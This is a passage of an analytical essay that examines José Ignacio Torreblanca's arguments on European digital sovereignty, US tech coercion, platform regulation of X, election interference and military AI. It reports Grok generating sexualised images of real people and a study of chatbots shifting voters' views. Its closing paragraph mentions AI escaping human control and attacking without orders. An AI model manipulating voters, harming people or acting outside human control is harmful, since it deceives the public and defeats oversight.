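In *Big tech, Donald Trump, and "techno-imperialism"* (2025), written for ECFR for Trump's inauguration, Torreblanca warned that Europe could become a "digital vassal" of the United States. He said the conflict was between "certain tech oligarchs and democratic governance", not between the two continents, and therefore advised the EU to keep its platform rules separate from trade and security policy. A month later, Trump's memorandum tied platform rules to trade. By 2026 Torreblanca instead wanted the EU to use trade policy against technological coercion and to assess American suppliers as a security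 risk, as it already did with Chinese ones. In the 4liberty.eu interview, he says that Europeans had been watching Russia and China and "did not realize" that their closest ally would use their dependence too.

His view that these deeper ties now make Europe more vulnerable to the United States than to China is plausible for cloud services and AI. But a shallower tie can do more damage if the supplier is more willing to cut it. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, some European makers of car parts had to stop production lines within two months. None of his American cases caused as much industrial damage. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) recommends reducing reliance on both countries.

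Torreblanca also overstates one piece of evidence about American intentions. He writes that the US National Security Strategy of December 2025 openly legitimises the use of technological superiority to transform European politics. The strategy calls for "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations", but it doesn't propose using American technology to do this.

### What he means by sovereignty

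In the interview, Torreblanca places sovereignty on a continuum between autarky, in which a country makes everything itself, and full dependence. He thinks autarky is impossible in digital technology and might not be desirable. He judges Europe's sovereignty by how vulnerable it is to coercion and what it could do to deter that coercion. By that standard, a country can become more sovereign without making more of its own technology, for instance by finding a second supplier or a credible way to retaliate.

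Citing Denmark, Torreblanca says that to deter an opponent, a country need not be able to win a war, only to impose "a cost that is above zero". That can't be enough. A threat deters when the damage it would do, multiplied by the chance that Europe carries it out, is greater than what the other side hopes to gain. If Washington expects large gains from weaker European rules, the threat of a small loss won't stop it, and neither will the threat of a large one if it doubts that 27 governments would agree to act.

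### A ministry with one cloud provider

A European interior ministry could plausibly rent its email, documents, databases and staff log-ins from one American company. AFP reported in Dawn in April 2026 that a Future of Technology Institute study had found that national security systems in 23 of 28 European countries seemed to rely on American technology.

In the worst case, the United States orders the company to stop serving the ministry. Sanctions on the minister or a few officials, as in Khan's case, are more likely. The United States could also leave the service running but make it worse. ECFR's *Get over your X* says the United States might sell Europe inferior chips, digital services or AI models. Threatening any of these might be enough to change the ministry's policy.

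The ministry might have some time before its cloud services stopped. *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) quotes Microsoft's April 2025 promise to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions recent statements that cloud services would run for at least six months after a cut-off. Neither assurance binds the US government, and six months is probably too short to move a large ministry's databases.

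The ministry can't retaliate by itself, but the EU could. The anti-coercion instrument lets it restrict American companies' access to public contracts and the services market. It also permits export controls, as ECFR's *Instrument of control* points out. But the Commission may take four months to examine a case, and the member states must then vote. The ministry's staff could lose their email on the first day. Retaliation would also have to spare the ministry's own provider for as long as the ministry needed it.

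To reduce the risk in advance, Torreblanca would limit how much a government may buy from one company, and says it should not depend on a single provider for 90 per cent of its needs. Such a limit is easy to check but can mislead. If the ministry moved 40 per cent of its data to a European company but not its log-in system, its measured dependence would fall to 60 per cent, yet one order could still lock staff out of nearly everything. Moving the log-ins, keeping a current backup elsewhere and rehearsing the switch would protect the ministry better and probably cost less.

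### His programme

Torreblanca's 2026 paper proposes that the EU build its own technology, deter coercion until that technology is ready, and protect democratic debate from digital interference. To protect debate, he relies mainly on the DSA, the DMA and the Commission's "democratic shield" for elections.

The list of technologies to build comes from von der Leyen's instructions to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty. It includes semiconductors, cloud computing, AI, quantum computing and space technology. Torreblanca accepts that building them will take years and be "extremely costly". Critics doubt that Europe will spend enough. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* notes that the EU's planned €20 billion for AI factories over five years was less than a tenth of what the three biggest American cloud providers planned to invest in 2025 alone. IE University's *Beyond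 LEGO* (2025) recommends targeted investment in European alternatives, which would cost less than replacing everything.

He proposes four kinds of tools for the years in between. Trade policy could exploit the American surplus in digital services. Competition policy could reduce the market power of large platforms, and common European taxes or other fiscal instruments could pay for investment. Governments could also prefer European suppliers or exclude foreign ones from critical sectors. He is least convincing on competition. In the interview he says Europe cannot break up Google, because Washington would treat this as an attack on its main asset against China. The same reaction would make smaller competition measures risky too.

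He also sees ASML as a means of pressure. The Dutch restrictions were his example of European weakness, but he argues in the interview that if others want Europe to withhold an asset from China, Europe can also use that asset for itself. This would be difficult in practice. Most advanced American chips are made in Taiwan, so a ban on sales to the United States would miss its main target. ASML also needs American parts.

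*Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* adds a fourth front, alliances with countries such as Brazil that face similar pressure. It also calls the European technological base a "Eurostack", which is also the name of an initiative that calls for alternatives to American companies at every layer, from data storage to search engines. In the interview Torreblanca criticises that name because Canada, Japan or South Korea might feel excluded. He would prefer a "democracy stack" to which other democracies contribute their own technology. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Canada and Europe need to build a firewall against US tech coercion* makes a similar case for working with Canada.

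Sharing the work would make it cheaper, but Europe would have to judge which partners it can trust. In 2022, Torreblanca listed the United States first among the allies for shared technological sovereignty. A democracy stack would be safer if no single member, whatever its present government, could switch off a part that the others need.

### Could Europe win a contest of threats?

Economists and foreign policy analysts disagree about whether deterrence would work. A blog post from Trier University argues that the United States has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer each European step with a more damaging one. The post suggests buying time by compensating the European industries that American measures hit. *Keep ice cool*, one of ECFR's own papers on Greenland, warns that retaliatory tariffs would be "self-harm". It estimates that American importers bear 96 per cent of the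 cost of US tariffs, and argues that European tariffs would likewise hurt Europeans.

Tobias Gehrke (2025), in *Brussels Hold'em*, is more optimistic. He finds that Europe has "cards" in trade, technology, infrastructure and finance, though he tells governments to weigh the drawbacks of using each. In a June 2026 paper, *Europe's strategic options to counter US economic coercion under Trump 2.0*, Demarais, Gehrke and Torreblanca set out ways to mitigate, deter and escalate, but concede that Washington has strong financial leverage because Europe relies on the dollar. European cloud companies would not remove that reliance.

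The best evidence for deterrence is the dispute over Greenland in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs. The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) argues that Europe's threat to use the anti-coercion instrument showed that Trump responds to pressure. He withdrew his threat, but share prices had fallen sharply that week and NATO's secretary general had been negotiating with him, so it is hard to know how much the European threat contributed.

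### The EU's 2026 package

In June 2026 the Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package that adopts part of Torreblanca's programme. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, it includes a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels for assessing how sovereign and secure a service is. The aim is to prevent any supplier from having a "kill switch" over sensitive public systems. The Act resembles his proposal to limit dependence through public procurement. It would protect the systems it covers, but it would not deter Washington from cutting off other European users.

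The four levels are also an answer to the objection that sovereignty has no agreed measure, though any such scale involves a choice about which risks matter most. In an earlier framework for buying its own cloud services, from October 2025, the Commission scored suppliers on eight criteria, giving supply chains 20 per cent of the weight and exposure to foreign law 10 per cent. By Torreblanca's benchmark, exposure to foreign law should probably count for more, since Khan lost his account because of American sanctions law.

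Virkkunen drew more attention to that exposure in June. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, reports that Virkkunen expected American providers to struggle with the strictest requirements because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data a US company holds abroad. If the strictest level excludes any supplier subject to a non-EU government, it will also exclude Canadian and Japanese companies, and the result will look more like a Eurostack than a democracy stack.

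Another objection is that Europe can't become sovereign by regulating technology that others own. Torreblanca partly agrees, calling regulation necessary but insufficient. A European law can govern how an American company serves Europe, but it can't make the US government allow the service to continue. Chavez suggests that the United States could reduce this problem itself. It can't promise never to cut off its allies or access their data, but it could set clear rules for both and eventually write them into law. Such rules would make Europe less vulnerable without any new European technology, provided Europeans believed that the next administration would keep them.

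## The dangers he sees in disinformation, generative AI and military AI

Torreblanca also sees a threat to sovereignty when foreign governments or companies try to change European policy by influencing voters. He has much better evidence that these attempts happen than that they work.

### How platforms divide voters

In their 2021 ECFR paper, Franke and Torreblanca trace the harm to how social media companies earn money. The companies sell their users' attention to advertisers, so they earn more when people stay longer, and this rewards posts that stir up emotion. Franke and Torreblanca think the result is more polarisation and less trust in institutions, which foreign states can exploit with their own campaigns. In his 2026 paper, Torreblanca adds that sympathetic politicians in the targeted country often spread the material further. He cites Margarita Simonyan, a director of Russian state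 media, who said her outlets exist for the same reason as Russia's defence ministry.

Later research on Twitter, now X, supports the link this account draws between attention and emotion. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what the platform's algorithm showed some 800 users in early 2023 with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed.

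In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied how the algorithm affects users' opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but did not become more hostile to the other party. Users who moved to the chronological feed kept their views, perhaps because they still followed the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to.

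The experiment shows that a platform can shift political opinions by how it ranks posts, which is the power Torreblanca fears in Elon Musk's hands. It does not show the growing hostility that his 2021 account predicts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find some increase in hostility in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. They changed how many hostile political posts about 1,250 X users saw over ten days, and the users' feelings towards the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

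### The 2016 US election

Torreblanca writes that during the 2016 US presidential election, the hacking of the Democratic Party's servers and the exposure of up to 136 million people to fake news, the largest figure he cites, amplified polarisation in the country. Russian military intelligence did hack the Democrats, and the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, did run fake American accounts.

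His figure is close to Facebook's October 2017 estimate that 126 million people might have seen something from the agency. Facebook counted anyone whose feed had included at least one of the agency's posts over about two years, part of which fell after the election. It estimated that these posts made up about one in 23,000 items in people's feeds.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed almost 1,500 Americans several times during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian posts. Exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation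 or voting.

A survey of this size could miss a very small effect, and Trump's victory depended on about 78,000 votes in three states. The hack may also have mattered more than the fake accounts. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that the stolen emails probably helped Trump win, because journalists reported on them for weeks. If so, newspapers and television caused much of the damage, which better rules for social media would not have prevented.

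Torreblanca also writes that Russian interference was "particularly visible" in the 2016 Brexit referendum. The British parliament's intelligence committee reported in 2020 that the government had neither seen nor sought evidence of successful interference.

### Catalonia

In October 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that Spain's Constitutional Court had suspended. Torreblanca calls the Russian operation around it the most serious external threat to national sovereignty in Spain's recent democratic history. He says Moscow wanted to weaken the EU and NATO, and that it used state media, social media manipulation, alliances with separatists, and sympathisers on the far right and far left.

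Some of this is well established. The Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik covered the crisis heavily, and associates of the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, had contacts with Russians. In 2022 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that a Russian emissary had offered Puigdemont money and soldiers the day before the Catalan parliament declared independence. Puigdemont did not accept the offer.

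The scale of the online campaign, the Kremlin's part in it and its effect are disputed. In November 2017 Spanish ministers said that many messages had come from Russian territory, but they did not blame the Russian government. *Bots Increase Exposure to Negative and Inflammatory Content in Online Social Systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) analysed about 4 million Twitter posts on the referendum. It found that automated accounts bombarded influential supporters of independence with violent content, but it did not establish who ran the accounts.

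Torreblanca's sources don't settle these questions, because they concern contacts and networks and can't show how many Catalans changed their minds. He cites a story about Venezuelan networks from El País, where he was opinion editor at the time, and a Washington Post opinion piece from the day after the vote. He also cites a New York Times investigation into a 2019 trip to Moscow by an adviser to Puigdemont, and a 2024 newspaper report on Russian influence in Spain.

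The separatists did not need Russia to win support either. About 1.9 million people voted for independence in a non-binding poll in 2014, and about 2 million did in 2017. Torreblanca's ranking could still be right even if Russia had little effect on the crisis, because Spain has faced few external threats to its sovereignty since it became a democracy.

### Musk and Alternative for Germany

In 2021 Torreblanca mainly blamed authoritarian states for foreign interference. By 2026 he feared that the United States would use American platforms to copy Russian tactics. His main example is Musk's support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, before the German election of February 2025. Musk wrote on X in December 2024 that only the AfD could save Germany, interviewed its candidate for chancellor, Alice Weidel, on the platform, and addressed a party rally by video.

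Torreblanca writes that this had "a significant political impact". The AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote, twice its share in 2021, but polls had already put it at around 19 per cent before Musk's endorsement. Even the small rise after that is hard to attribute to him, because on the evening of the endorsement a man drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, and migration became a dominant issue in the campaign.

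Torreblanca also thinks Musk had another kind of impact, by making it more acceptable to play down Germany's past. Musk told the rally that Germany focused too much on past guilt. This influence might not show up in one election result, and Torreblanca offers no other measure of it.

Foreign media owners took sides in European elections long before Musk. Rupert Murdoch, an American citizen since 1985, owns British newspapers that endorse parties. But X's influence is harder to see than a newspaper's, because users can't see how it ranks posts. Musk's activity also extends well beyond one country. GPAHE's *Beyond AfD* (2026), a tracker by an American anti-extremism campaign group, lists France's Marine Le Pen and Spain's Vox among those he backs. The Wall Street Journal's *European Leaders See New Dangers in U.S.-Owned Social-Media Companies* (2026) reports that alleged Russian meddling and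 tensions with Washington are fuelling calls for tighter regulation.

### Deepfakes and chatbots

Franke and Torreblanca wrote in 2021 that deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, had already tricked EU politicians, but they did not name a case. The best-known case at the time was a series of video calls in which European parliamentarians thought they were speaking to Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Two Russian pranksters later told The Verge that they had used make-up, not AI.

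Franke and Torreblanca were right that the problem would grow. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) warn in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* against treating the recording as the cause. They note that many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions, and that some Slovak politicians spread disinformation themselves.

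Chatbots may be more persuasive than fakes. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked voters to discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In Canada and Poland, the conversation moved voters who had opposed the candidate about ten points toward the candidate on a 100-point scale. The effect was smaller in the United States.

The researchers recruited people for these conversations. A foreign propagandist would find that hard to do on a large scale, but a company whose chatbot millions of people already use would not. Torreblanca's question of who owns a technology therefore applies to chatbots at least as much as to social media, but his 2026 paper mentions ChatGPT mainly for how fast it spread.

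### The fine on X

The DSA, which is central to Torreblanca's plan for protecting democracy, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025. In *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy*, Geese (2025), a Green member of the European Parliament, explains that the Commission objected to deceptive verification badges, poor advertising transparency and the obstruction of researchers who wanted data. Geese thought the Commission had not addressed the larger danger.

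In January 2026 the Commission widened an older investigation to cover X's recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks posts. It also began to investigate X's chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people.

According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has agreed on measures to improve transparency and give researchers access to data. Torreblanca had accused Musk of openly refusing to comply, so the agreement supports Torreblanca's belief that enforcement can work. Researchers could also use the data to find out whether X favours its owner's politics, which would base the argument about Musk on stronger evidence.

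The Commission is less open about its own work. Fabbri (2026) writes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission has not published the legal records behind its investigations. The text of the decision against X became public because a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

### How to open up X

Torreblanca returned to the subject in 2026 with ECFR's *Musk's War on European Democracy*, subtitled "How to open up X and fight back". It begins with Britain, where Musk had called the prime minister a criminal, backed a far-right party and spread fabricated figures about rapes by migrants.

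Opening up a social network usually means making it interoperable. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Sovereignty Requires More Than European Tech* compares this with email, where someone with a Google address can write to someone who uses Proton. An interoperable X would let people leave and still follow friends who had stayed. Another version would let users stay on X but have an independent company choose and rank the posts they see.

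The economic argument is that people don't want to post the same holiday photographs on several networks. They use the one their friends are on, so a new network can't attract enough people to compete, however good it is. Bruegel argues that an interoperability rule could help. Szymielewicz (2026), in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, expects such a rule to break the largest platforms' monopoly over what their users see.

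The law is a long way from requiring this. The DMA obliges the largest messaging services to connect with rivals, but in July 2026 the Commission decided not to extend that duty to social networks. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Gullo (2026) criticised the decision in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up*. An extension would not have covered X anyway, because the duty applies only to companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". The Commission found that X met the thresholds for users and revenue but was not a gateway between businesses and their customers, as Corlin (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's X evades compliance with landmark EU antitrust regulation*. Szymielewicz suggests using the DSA or the planned Digital Fairness Act as well.

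Interoperability might also achieve less than its supporters hope. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who left the algorithmic feed did not return to their earlier views. Many users would probably never choose another ranking, and some would choose a more partisan one. But the owner of a network would lose influence over those who left, and could no longer count on friendships to keep the rest from leaving.

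### Free speech

Critics object that officials will use the fight against interference to control political speech. The conservative outlet Brussels Signal writes in *Brussels fears Musk, he fights the ancient fight for free speech* (2025) that one cannot protect democracy "by preventing people from hearing from dissenting voices". Civil liberties groups share part of this concern. In August 2024, before Musk interviewed Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton sent him a letter about his duties under the DSA. The EFF replied that interviews with candidates deserve the highest legal protection, and that spreading newsworthy political content is not in itself a systemic risk.

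The European Conservative's *From Regulation to Domination* applies the same objection to interoperability, warning that it would bring Brussels-approved safety standards into X users' feeds. Whether this happens would depend on how the rule was designed. A rule that let people choose whom to follow and who ranks the posts they see would impose nothing on those who liked X as it was.

Some of the alarm is exaggerated. In January 2025, Euronews (2025) found no public statement in which EU officials explicitly called for banning X, though France's foreign minister said that European law provides for such a ban. The EU did ban RT after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its General Court upheld the ban in *RT France v Council*. An article in Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that Musk's conduct poses the same problem, because he too was trying to influence European voters from abroad.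 But RT was an arm of a government at war, whereas Musk's endorsement of a legal party is ordinary political speech. Castro and del Castillo conclude that European authorities have practically no power to act against that endorsement.

In his 2026 paper, Torreblanca reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has compared European regulation to Chinese censorship, but he doesn't answer the charge in detail. His reply is mostly implicit in his view that public debate needs protection from private owners with "the capacity for systemic influence" as well as from states.

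This is a good argument for making X disclose how it ranks posts or let users choose another ranking, since either measure would still let Musk endorse anyone he liked. It is a weaker argument for making platforms remove disinformation, because someone must decide what is false. Torreblanca makes that decision harder by grouping false information with biased information and with support for parties "hostile to democracy". A Verfassungsblog article of February 2025 recommends keeping foreign interference, the protection of democracy and criticism of reactionary politics clearly separate. By that standard, a hidden Russian network and Musk's open support for the AfD call for different responses.

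### Military AI and deterrence

Torreblanca takes his argument about military AI from *The Age of AI* (2021), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He sets it out in the 2026 paper and in *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology*.

A government's threat of retaliation can deter an attack only if its opponent knows roughly what weapons the government has and what they can do. In Torreblanca's account, nuclear weapons met this condition because everyone had seen their effects in 1945 and rivals could count and verify them. Governments with opposed ideologies therefore came to share a theory of deterrence and signed agreements to limit their arsenals.

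AI does not meet it. Nobody can judge the strength of software by counting it, and its owner may not know how well it will work in a war. Secrecy can also make the software more valuable. If a government showed that its AI could break into an enemy's air defences, the enemy would look for the flaw and fix it. The government may therefore prefer to hide the capability and use it in a surprise attack. But a hidden capability can't deter anyone, and a government that suspects its rival of having one has a reason to strike first.

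Torreblanca overstates the contrast with nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs helped to show that it had only a handful, but not until 1961, and the two countries first agreed to limit such missiles in 1972. Governments had to build the predictability he describes through reconnaissance and negotiation. They could do some of the same for AI, since large data centres are visible and chips can be counted, but this would reveal a country's computing power without showing what its software can do.

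AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, a danger Franke and Torreblanca named in 2021 as part of the worst case for Europe. A country with missile submarines can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its bases on land. If AI helped an enemy find the submarines, the country could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, and France keeps most of its weapons on four others. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation warn that believing an enemy can find the submarines could be dangerous even if the enemy can't.

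Torreblanca wants an international framework for deterrence and governance to prevent uncontrolled escalation, but he doesn't say what it should contain. The AI Act can't supply one, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

His main policy papers of 2021, 2024 and 2026 treat AI as something that governments and companies use against each other, and do not discuss AI escaping human control. He may have discussed that danger in his weekly El Mundo column, which he has written throughout the years since ChatGPT appeared. His argument about deterrence assumes that each government controls its own systems, so it doesn't cover an AI system that attacks without orders, which the threat of retaliation can't stop.
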